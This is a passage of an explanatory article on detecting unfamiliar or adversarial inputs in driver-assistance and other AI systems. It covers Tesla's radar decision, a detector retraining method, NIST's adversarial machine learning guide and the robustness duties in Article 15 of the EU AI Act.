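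The case is also relevant to whether to *use another sensor*. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. Jalopnik argues that radar would help because fog and glare affect it much less. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, claimed at the time that radar had made the combined signal noisier. A second sensor can detect a car hidden by fog, but it can also report obstacles that aren't there. NHTSA has asked Tesla for material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" that may show how the company weighed these effects.

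Extra sensors also cost money and need their own detectors of unfamiliar data. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* that three-dimensional scans are often sparse and incomplete, which makes it harder to distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

Wu and colleagues try to reduce the need for an alarm. They retrain an object detector on artificial examples that resemble known objects, so that it stops reporting unfamiliar things as familiar ones. On driving images, this cut such errors by 91% for one detector. It does this by making the detector less likely to report an unfamiliar thing at all. In a car, that would prevent braking for a harmless shape mistaken for a pedestrian, but another part of the system would still have to detect a fallen crate.

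### Official guidance and law

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the current edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), its voluntary guide to attacks on machine learning, in March 2025. The guide describes detecting attacks on a model as an open challenge and cites Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. It treats detecting unfamiliar inputs as a related challenge, because an adversarial image may or may not resemble the training data.

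In its guide, NIST names three kinds of defence against altered inputs that have held up relatively well: training on altered examples, averaging predictions over noisy copies of the input, and formal proofs about a network's behaviour. NIST does not include detectors among them, and it advises testing any defence against strong adaptive attacks.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which must have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Their security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including inputs designed to make a model err. The Article mentions backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to handle faults and unexpected conditions. Developers must state accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use.

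Article 15 doesn't require a particular detector or set a maximum rate of misses or false alarms. A developer could argue that a detector is not appropriate for a given system, but would still have to make the system resilient to attack in some other way.

The duty does not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Cars come under separate EU rules on vehicle approval, so Article 15 does not apply directly to a driver-assistance system such as Tesla's.
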